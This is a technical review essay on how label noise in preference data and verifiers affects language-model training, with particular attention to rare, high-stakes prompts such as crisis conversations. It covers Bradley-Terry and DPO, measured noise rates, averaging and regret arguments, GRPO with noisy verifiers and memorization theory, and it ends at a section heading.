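# Whether label noise in preference data matters most for rare, high-stakes model behaviors

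## Preference labels, their errors, and three meanings of "rare"

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers train language models on these data to instill qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact, or the refusal of dangerous requests. The judge may be a paid contractor, an ordinary user, a specialist or another AI model, and every one of them sometimes picks the response that the developers would consider worse. Researchers call these errors label noise, and the share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate, ε. Many of the errors may cancel out over a large dataset, but they may also do the most damage where data are scarce and a single bad answer could cause serious harm, as with a user in a suicidal crisis. Researchers disagree about which of these happens, partly because they measure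 different things as "noise" and mean different things by "rare".

### From a pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response is better. Developers usually sample the responses from the model they are training, or from a close relative of it, and show them side by side to a rater. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rating scales that also record how much better the preferred response is, some of which allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" response need not be correct, because the rater may have picked the better of two wrong answers.

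The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Developers then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. This problem has a known ideal solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their point of departure.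 The ideal model gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the reward, which gives β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO therefore puts only the first term into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the pairs, with no separate reward model.

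In both methods, a wrong label pushes the worse response up and the better one down. The push is strongest when the model's current ranking contradicts the label, so a mislabeled pair most affects a model that had firmly ranked the two responses correctly.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for frequent rater errors on close pairs but very few on lopsided ones. If one response leads by eight points, the model gives the worse response only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being preferred. Real raters make such mistakes more often. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on training neural networks from human comparisons, therefore assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the error rate at 5% or higher however obvious the choice. The standard reward-model and DPO losses have no such floor. This could matter for safety data, where the gap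 between a refusal and a working recipe for poison should be among the largest.

### Random, instance-dependent and systematic errors

Suppose a prompt asks how many paracetamol tablets an adult can safely take in a day, and a rater who knows the answer hits the wrong key. This error is random noise because it doesn't depend on what the prompt and responses contain. The next rater will probably label the pair correctly.

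With instance-dependent noise, labeling errors are more likely on some items than on others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the error probability as a function ρ(x) of the item x; random noise is the special case in which ρ is the same for every item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give an example that suggests how this can happen. One annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving 100 out of 100 to the one that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentioned maximizing power output. Technical wording can hide a danger, so errors should be more common on prompts that use it.

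Systematic error recurs whenever a given feature is present, and collecting more labels from the same source does not remove it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. For example, a prompt might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, and raters might compare a polished but false reassurance with a clumsily worded but correct warning. Raters who know no pharmacology may repeatedly choose the reassurance.

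Systematic error is also instance-dependent, but it deserves its own name because taking a majority vote doesn't correct it. If 25 independent raters each err with probability 30%, their majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. If the polished style raises each rater's error probability to 70%, the majority is wrong more than 98% of the time.

### When is a label wrong?

All of these definitions assume a right answer, meaning the judgment the developers intend, such as that of a careful expert. Raters often disagree for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair and found substantive disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Raters also disagreed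 about refusals. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. A rater who preferred the suggestions may have read too fast or may think mild physical correction is acceptable, and the recorded label is the same in both cases.

Asking the same person twice helps somewhat. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which a difference in values can't explain. But repetition reveals only unstable judgments. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "emotionally supportive" will give the unintended answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators were more lenient in a dataset of harm ratings, where the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful,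 on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

Experts can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts after a joint 90-minute training session. The eight rating factors scored between 0.087 and 0.295 on a reliability index where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Disagreement was among the highest on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 on a five-point scale, against 0.46 for replies about ADHD. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for how well they marked the limits of an AI's role, consistently applying a standard, explained in an interview, that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI earned a high grade. Three people are too few to show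 how psychiatrists in general divide, but their ratings show that asking what a careful expert would say may not yield a single answer.

Developers therefore have to choose a standard, and the noise rate depends on which one they choose. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying changeable safety policies, rechecks the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF under a different rubric. The labels that were errors under one rubric but not the other were mostly for borderline cases, in which a neutrally worded factual reply could still help someone do harm.

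### Noise rates from 1% to 48%

Published noise rates differ by a factor of more than thirty. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reported that 19–37% of preferences from crowd workers are noisy. The range comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where two human labelers disagreed 19% of the time excluding ties and 37% of the time including them. That study's 58 labelers were mostly graduate students, whom it counts as experts rather than crowd workers, and nobody compared their choices with a known right answer.

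We can estimate each rater's error rate from how often two raters disagree. If both err independently at rate ε on a two-way choice, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. The formula does not apply to the 37% figure, which allows ties and so involves a three-way choice. The true error rate could also be higher than 11% if the raters' errors are not independent, because two raters who believe the same fluent falsehood agree, and the disagreement rate does not count their shared error.

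Comparing crowd workers' labels with the developers' own judgment comes closer to the definition of label noise. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset, reports that researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time. That implies the crowd workers' noise rate was about 37% if the researchers were always right, or about 25% if the researchers erred independently and just as often.

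Pan and colleagues produced their 2026 estimates by running Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. No person checked whether the flagged labels were wrong.

The gap between 1.44% and 38.97% probably reflects differences in the labeling task as well as in the raters' care. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues used a severity score for each response, split at the median, rather than a choice between two responses. Scoring one response is likely easier than comparing two. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a related dataset, crowd workers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless. Agreement also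 depends on how the comparison is phrased. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed on 69% of pairs when asked about helpfulness and 67% when asked about safety, but on 62% when a single question covered both.

The HH-RLHF figure may have the opposite problem. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues report for Anthropic's data, which suggests that the program evaluated each response separately. A good response would then be labeled bad if it lost to a better one, and a mediocre response would be labeled good if it beat a terrible one. A classifier would find contradictions in such data even if no rater had made a mistake.

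A low figure can also mislead. If every rater had marked polished medical falsehoods as safe, a classifier would learn the pattern and flag none of them. The 1.44% is therefore stronger evidence that the labels are predictable than that they are right, and it includes no separate rate for the most dangerous prompts.

An overall rate also leaves out the direction of the errors. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of chatbot conversations with clinicians' ratings. The judge underestimated the risk in 4.5% of 1,350 rating pairs and overestimated it in 3.9%. The two rates are nearly equal, but a missed crisis and an unneeded warning do very different amounts of harm.

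### Three tails and one sum

Writers on this subject often say that noise matters "in the tail", and the phrase has at least three meanings.

"The tail" can refer to rare prompts, the kinds with few examples in the training data. It can also refer to the high-reward tail, the small share of possible responses that score highest and that training makes more likely. The formula for the ideal model shows how large this increase can be. Suppose the starting model gives a certain response once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 7β above all the others. Since e^7 is about 1,100, the ideal trained model gives that response roughly half the time. Finally, "the tail" can refer to severe outcomes, in which one failure does great harm.

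Any one of these can occur without the others. One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied includes a request for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", which is a rare prompt, but a bad answer to it hurts nobody. Questions about everyday medicines are common, and a wrong answer can kill someone. Every prompt, even a common one like "Hello", has a high-reward tail. Prompts that are rare in use can also be common in the training data, because developers can seek out dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues built their dataset from prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and more than half of the answers in it are unsafe.

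Expected harm puts the pieces together. Sort the prompts that users send into kinds, numbered k, and add up

expected harm = Σ_k (frequency_k × failure probability_k × severity_k).

In an invented example, ordinary prompts make up 99.9% of use, fail 2% of the time and do one unit of harm per failure, which adds about 0.02 units to the expected harm per prompt. Crisis prompts make up the other 0.1%, fail 5% of the time and do 1,000 units of harm per failure, which adds 0.05. If label noise doubles the failure probability on crisis prompts, total expected harm rises from 0.07 to 0.12, but the overall failure rate rises only from 2.003% to 2.008%, which is too small a change to show up in an average test score.

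Severity is the hardest term to estimate. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of harm separately, but the two ratings correlated at 0.91, so the raters hardly distinguished them. The sum also treats one catastrophe as equal to many small harms that add up to the same total, which not everyone will accept.

Label noise affects this sum by changing the failure probabilities. It matters most for rare, high-stakes behavior if the extra failures it causes there, weighted by severity, exceed those it causes everywhere else. There are four views on whether they do. The first is that errors mostly cancel out over a large dataset, and what the model learns from common prompts carries over to rare ones. The second is that errors cancel out only when there are many examples, so noise raises the failure probability most where examples are fewest. The third is that the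 consistency of the errors matters most, because random errors cancel out with enough data, while errors that recur with some feature of the response do not. The fourth is that the main danger comes from responses that no rater compared and that training then pushes the model toward, rather than from the labels.

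## The view that noise in feedback mostly averages out

Random labeling errors make preference data less informative, but they don't favor any particular wrong answer. If labels are right more often than wrong, the better response still wins most comparisons, and more data makes its lead clearer. A reward model can also apply what it learns from one kind of prompt to another. It can learn from thousands of ordinary conversations that false reassurance is bad, then apply that to a user in crisis, even if it saw few crisis prompts and some of those were mislabeled. On this view, the best protection for rare cases is a large dataset, and perfecting individual labels is usually a poor use of money.

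### What random flips do to a preference

Let p be the probability that a rater who makes no slips prefers response A to response B. Now suppose that a fraction ε of labels flip at random. A label can favor A because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The probability of seeing a label for A is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

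The flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. When ε is below one half, this factor is positive, so the lead shrinks but doesn't change sign. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the observed preference for A is 0.70, so the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Detecting a lead half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many labels, because chance variation in the share of n labels that favor A is roughly proportional to 1/√n. If noise flips each label independently with probability ε, it multiplies the expected lead by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

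| Noise rate ε | Observed preference when p = 0.9 | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 100 |

The rule is most accurate for close pairs and somewhat underestimates the number of labels needed for lopsided ones. At p = 0.9, a majority of five clean labels is wrong less than 1% of the time. If noise lowers the observed preference to 0.70, matching that accuracy takes 31 labels, about six times as many.

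Even so, noisy labels can be better value than accurate ones. If an expert never makes a mistake and a crowd worker makes one 25% of the time, the crowd worker's labels are better value for close pairs whenever they cost less than a quarter as much as the expert's.

The flips preserve the ranking of the responses but shrink the gap between their scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 0.9 corresponds to a score lead of 2.2 points. Flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that preference to 0.70 and the lead to 0.85 points. Larger leads shrink the most. No observed preference can exceed 0.75 at this flip rate, so even an eight-point lead, such as a refusal might have over a recipe for poison, comes out as 1.1 points. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either response and the penalty strength β is 1. The ideal trained model would then give the recipe about once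 in 3,000 tries with the true scores, and once in four with the compressed ones. Developers can compensate by lowering β, but only if they know the scores are compressed.

### A guarantee for new prompts

A model must also rank responses to prompts that nobody labeled, which is a harder problem than counting votes on a single pair. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a guarantee for this case that covers DPO and several related methods.

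They consider two models of noise. In ε-mislabeled data, each label flips with probability ε, as in the derivation above. In ω-uncertain data, the rater picks the better response with probability σ(lead/ω), where the lead is the true difference in score. A larger ω makes the rater less reliable, especially on close pairs. At ω = 3, for example, the rater errs 27% of the time on a three-point lead and about 6% on an eight-point lead.

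The theorem concerns a simplified picture of a language model. The model turns each prompt into a vector of nearly constant length, so that every prompt is a point on a sphere with d dimensions. Prompts for which one answer is right cluster around one direction, and prompts for which the opposite answer is right cluster around another. A parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart and there are N training examples, then with high probability the model misranks at most a share

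c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

of new pairs, where c is a constant. The noise rate does not appear in this bound. The bound holds for every ε up to one half minus a margin on the order of ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N / N), which shrinks as the dataset grows.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the clusters. With d = 4,096, as in some Llama models, and γ = 1, the exponent is −273 and the error is practically zero. With d = 512 and γ = 1/8, the exponent is −0.75 and the bound is almost uninformative. Im and Li also find that the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic terms. This expression has the same noise factor as the vote count.

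Two features of the proof limit how far it applies to rare prompts. It covers only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far, so it doesn't apply to a model that trains long enough to fit individual wrong labels. It also gives each of the two clusters half of the data, so it includes no rare prompts. Im and Li remark that if the error probability varies between examples, the theorem should still apply with the average rate. That is reasonable with two large clusters. But if raters err 80% of the time on a separate kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data, and 10% of the time elsewhere, the average noise rate is only 10.7% even though most of the labels on the rare prompts are wrong.

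Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements that test for particular traits. As they flipped more labels, accuracy fell sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The model's average internal representations of the two sides were 5.1 apart for the safety trait and 18.3 apart for the other. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two sides better and tolerated more noise. Two traits are too few to show that safety judgments are generally more fragile, but the result shows that the same noise rate can reduce accuracy more for one behavior than for another.

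### The low-stakes argument

Alignment researchers have another argument for averaging, for systems that keep learning while people use them. It applies when the stakes are low, meaning that any small set of decisions matters little and only average behavior over a long period counts.

Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total outcome, assuming that the system behaves well afterward. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of what happened. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, on the order of

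ρk√T.

Learning theorists call this loss regret. Because it grows with the square root of T, the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks toward zero. If ρ = 1 and k = 100, then, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.1 units per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. The bound also allows for changes in what users ask. The system may do badly on a new kind of request until it retrains on the new data, but when the stakes are low, those mistakes do little harm.

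Feedback can be noisy as long as it is unbiased, meaning right on average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the sum of T errors typically grows only as √T, while a consistent signal grows in proportion to T. Labels flipped at random with probability ε are not quite unbiased, because the flips shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2ε. But if ε is the same everywhere, this weakens each training step without changing its average direction. Errors correlated with some feature of the response don't cancel in this way.

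The √T bound has been proved only for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill leads to the best solution. Neural network losses are not convex. The usual reply is to compare the system with the best model that the same training method could have found, since any difficulty in finding good solutions would hold back an aligned model too. This heuristic is plausible but unproven.

A more serious limit for rare, high-stakes behavior is the size of ρ. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with the total at stake. If a single decision can lose a million units, the bound in the example rises from 100,000 units to 100 billion, while a million ordinary decisions are worth at most a million units in total. The argument depends on no single decision being catastrophic, so it gives no reason to think that label noise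 is harmless where one can be.

Crisis conversations with a chatbot fall somewhere in between. A service that had a million conversations a day, 0.1% of them involving a crisis, and retrained once a month would handle about 30,000 crisis conversations before it could correct a fault. Each one is a tiny part of the service's total effect, so the stakes could count as low in the formal sense even though a failure might lead to someone's death.

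### Experiments that flip preference labels

In their 2024 experiments, Gao and colleagues measured how much harm a given amount of noise does. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model, small by current standards, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labeled the pairs using the reward model's scores, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the language model with DPO. They measured success by how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the starting model's.

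At noise rates below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, likely because the number of labels needed grows faster at higher noise rates. Going from 10% to 20% noise raises that number from 1.6 to 2.8 times the clean number, but going from 30% to 40% raises it from about 6 to 25 times. A large dataset can more easily supply the extra labels for the first increase than for the second. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time on both tasks tested, summarizing Reddit posts and answering users helpfully.

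Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference among the three at the same noise rate. However, under all three kinds of noise, the better response in every pair was more likely to win than to lose, which is the condition under which averaging works.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close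 pairs, between the two observed values. It also predicts the loss of confidence that Wu observed. Confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test set to almost none with half the labels swapped, while confident wrong predictions did not increase.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same pattern across several datasets. Reward models were fairly robust with 30% of labels flipped, and their predicted probabilities drifted toward 0.5. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with 25% random corruption scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and remained competitive with the uncorrupted version. However, 25% corruption probably made fewer than 25% of the labels wrong, because labels at 100% corruption were entirely random, and random labels are sometimes right.

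Wu's results also show that the same overall noise rate can have different effects depending on which labels are wrong. Swapping a random 30% of labels changed the smaller model's preference on 20% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps changed 23%, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps changed 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were random.

DPO tolerates noise about as well as reward models do when it is tested on ranking responses, but the results are less reassuring when researchers look at the responses the model writes. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model's ranking accuracy was 63.3% with the original labels, 62.9% with 20% flipped at random and 57.0% with 40% flipped at random. Flipping just 10% based on response length lowered accuracy to 51.7%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026)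 compared the responses of models trained on flipped labels with those of a model trained on the original labels, using 2,000 prompts and a reward model as judge. DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5 with 30% flipped, where 50 would mean that the noise did no harm.

The compressed gaps may explain part of this difference. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but a language model's behavior also depends on the size of the gap. A model can therefore keep nearly all its ranking accuracy and still write noticeably worse responses.

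### Noisy verifiers

Developers also train models with verifiers, automatic checks such as test suites that decide whether a response earns a reward. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards, and makes above-average responses more likely.

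Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how verifier errors affect this process. They define J as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or the share of correct responses that the verifier rewards minus the share of wrong responses that it rewards. If both kinds of error occur at rate ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, the same factor that shrinks preferences. In the simplest case, the probability b that the model gives a bad response changes at the rate

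db/dt = −η(J/s)b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If the verifier rewards correct responses more often than wrong ones, bad responses die out. If the two rates are equal, the model drifts without improving, and if wrong responses earn rewards more often, they take over. Above the threshold, Rad and colleagues conclude, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends up. A verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

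They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the validation problems on the first attempt. It solved 20.8% after training with a clean verifier, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. The threshold therefore matched the theory. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, which was too early to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

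The equation predicts that noise slows training more for behaviors that must almost never fail. When nearly every response in a group is good, a perfect verifier gives almost all of them the same reward, so the spread is small and a lone bad response gets a large penalty. If the verifier sometimes rejects good responses, the rewards always vary and the bad response stands out less. Rad and colleagues show that with such a verifier the failure probability falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². Reaching a 0.01% failure rate therefore takes 100 times as long as reaching 1%, compared with 10 times as long with a perfect verifier. If the noisy verifier wrongly rejects 25% of good responses and wrongly accepts 25% of bad ones, the formulas imply that it needs about 4 times as much training as the perfect one to reach 1%, and about 43 times as much to reach 0.01%.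 So noise that only slows learning can leave a dangerous behavior in place for as long as any developer is likely to train.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested moderate noise more closely. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability ε that they inverted all the test results for all 16 of the model's responses. An inversion makes every above-average response below average by the same amount, so the expected training signal is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. This excludes a fixed penalty for badly formatted responses, which the noise did not affect.

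| Noise rate | Average score late in training | Difference from clean training, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

With up to 20% noise, the average stayed within one point of clean training. The intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of about three points at 20%. They reflect only the differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

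Inverting whole groups may also be less harmful than most forms of noise. The best score with no noise was 0.900. At a noise rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when whole groups were inverted, 0.864 when each response's results were flipped separately, and 0.854 when each test result was flipped separately. Separate flips can reorder the responses within a group, which scrambles the comparison that GRPO relies on. The two lower scores each come from only two runs, but they suggest that the main result does not hold for every kind of random error.

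Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so errors from different passes could cancel out. An error in an answer key is repeated on every pass. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of error in mathematics in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned surprisingly well from answer keys that were entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked one of these datasets and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing those, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were.

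The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A loss of about 1.5 points at 10% noise lies well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval, although the tasks and models differ. Real errors at high rates did more damage. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of 600 database queries from a widely used training set and corrected them by hand. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

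### Averages over common prompts

All of these experiments report average performance, and none reports results on rare prompts separately. An average can hide a failure confined to such prompts, as in the earlier expected-harm example. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the data would account for about nine of the 8,552 pairs in Wu's test set, and Plesner and colleagues' 90 validation problems would probably contain none.

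The experiments therefore support the averaging view for random errors on common prompts, at noise rates up to roughly 20–30%. They don't test the view's other claim, that what a model learns from common prompts protects it on rare ones. A direct test would add random noise at the same rate to all the training data, then measure the loss separately for types of prompts with thousands of training examples and those with only a few dozen.

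## The view that noise does most harm where examples are few

Random labeling errors average out only when several labels cover similar cases. A dataset might contain thousands of pairs about everyday medicines but only one about a user who takes an antidepressant and wants to add St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can interact dangerously with it. If the rater of that pair preferred a cheerful go-ahead to a warning, no other label contradicts the mistake. The model may learn the wrong answer, and the developers may not notice because few test prompts touch on the subject. On this view, random noise does little harm where data are plentiful but a lot where they are scarce, as they often are for dangerous situations.

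The argument depends on models learning from single examples in this way. Most of the theory and evidence on whether they do comes from image classification.

### Why a model may have to memorize single examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that memorizing training labels, including wrong ones, can be necessary for the best possible accuracy. Image classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training labels, including obviously wrong ones, even when they are right on only 50–80% of new images. This had puzzled researchers because standard theory treated such memorization as a fault that good training should prevent.

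Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, shown close up, in foliage and in flight. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which is what "long tail" means here. In a dataset, some subpopulations appear exactly once and others never appear. Feldman assumes that a learner often cannot label a subpopulation accurately until it has seen at least one example from it.

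Whether a single example is worth memorizing depends on how common its subpopulation is. Knowing the label will help if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, because it will come up again, but the label is practically useless if the subpopulation makes up a billionth. A learner that has seen only one example can't tell how common the subpopulation is, so it has to memorize the useless examples too to avoid missing the useful ones.

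Feldman measures memorization of example i, with input x_i and label y_i, as

mem(i) = P(model predicts y_i for x_i | trained with example i) − P(model predicts y_i for x_i | trained without it).

A value near 1 means that the model predicts the label correctly only when trained on that example. A value near 0 means that it can predict the label from the rest of the data, or that it didn't learn the label at all.

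He also calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorizing. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the learner trains on 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. On a two-way choice, the lowest achievable error rate is 8.5%, and a learner that guesses on these examples has an error rate 4 percentage points higher.

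The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a learner's only evidence is one label with a 25% chance of being wrong, following it gives a 25% error rate, while guessing between two answers gives 50%. The learner that makes the fewest errors overall therefore memorizes every such label, including the wrong ones. Feldman's theorem for noisy labels multiplies the added error from not memorizing by the probability that the label is right minus the probability of the next best answer. For a two-way choice with no other evidence, this difference is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that applies to averaging. At ε = 0.25, it halves the added error from 4 points to 2.

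When a subpopulation has many examples, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, so memorizing a wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful. Feldman notes that standard image datasets contain few wrong labels, mostly on unusual examples, and that developers have therefore tuned their training methods to memorize aggressively. Preference data can be much noisier, with an estimated 25–37% of labels wrong in HH-RLHF. A training method suited to nearly clean data may memorize too much on data this noisy.

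### Experiments with images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of a dataset. They gave each training image a memorization score, which measures how much more often models classified the image correctly when they were trained on it than when they were not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The most strongly memorized images included unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones, as the theory predicts.

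They also looked for single training images that strongly affected particular test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 888 such test images, nearly 9% of the test set, and 774 of these depended strongly on just one training image. Removing the influential training images lowered accuracy on the 888 from 72% to 45%, which accounted for 2.4 of the 2.5 percentage points lost in overall accuracy. On ImageNet, 2.9% of test images were affected.

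Feldman and Zhang's experiments show that one correct label can decide how a model treats a similar case. One wrong label would probably do corresponding damage, but they did not test this by changing labels. The strongest effects came almost entirely from near duplicates, such as photographs taken at the same event. Two users rarely describe a crisis in nearly the same words, so a single preference pair may affect fewer later cases than a single photograph does.

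More recently, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) blocked memorization directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each training image an arbitrary extra label and added a small component to the network that tried to predict this label. It could do so only if the network's internal representation still identified the individual image, so they penalized the network whenever the component succeeded.

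On the full ImageNet dataset, blocking memorization in this way raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. On a version built with few images for some classes, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. On a version with 10% wrong labels, blocking memorization improved test accuracy, and the network stopped fitting the wrong labels while still fitting most of the right ones. The penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on the mislabeled data was the same one at which the network lost the rare classes. Becker and colleagues did not test rare classes and wrong labels together, but their results suggest that suppressing memorization to keep out errors may also stop a model from learning rare cases.

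Becker and colleagues measured something different from Feldman and Zhang, so the evidence for Feldman's theory is less direct than it looks. The two groups' scores for individual images had a correlation of only 0.08. A network can retain details that identify an image without needing to train on that image to classify it correctly. The penalty may also have removed useful information along with the memorized details.

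Feldman's argument that a learner can't tell a useful example from a useless one may also have an answer. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize existing work for treating unusual but valid examples the same as erroneous ones. They describe an earlier proposal to separate valid rare examples from outliers by checking, among other things, whether independently trained models agree about them. This could identify garbled or meaningless prompts, but it would probably be less useful for the St John's wort pair, where the prompt and both responses are ordinary and only the label is wrong.

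### What memorized noise costs on average

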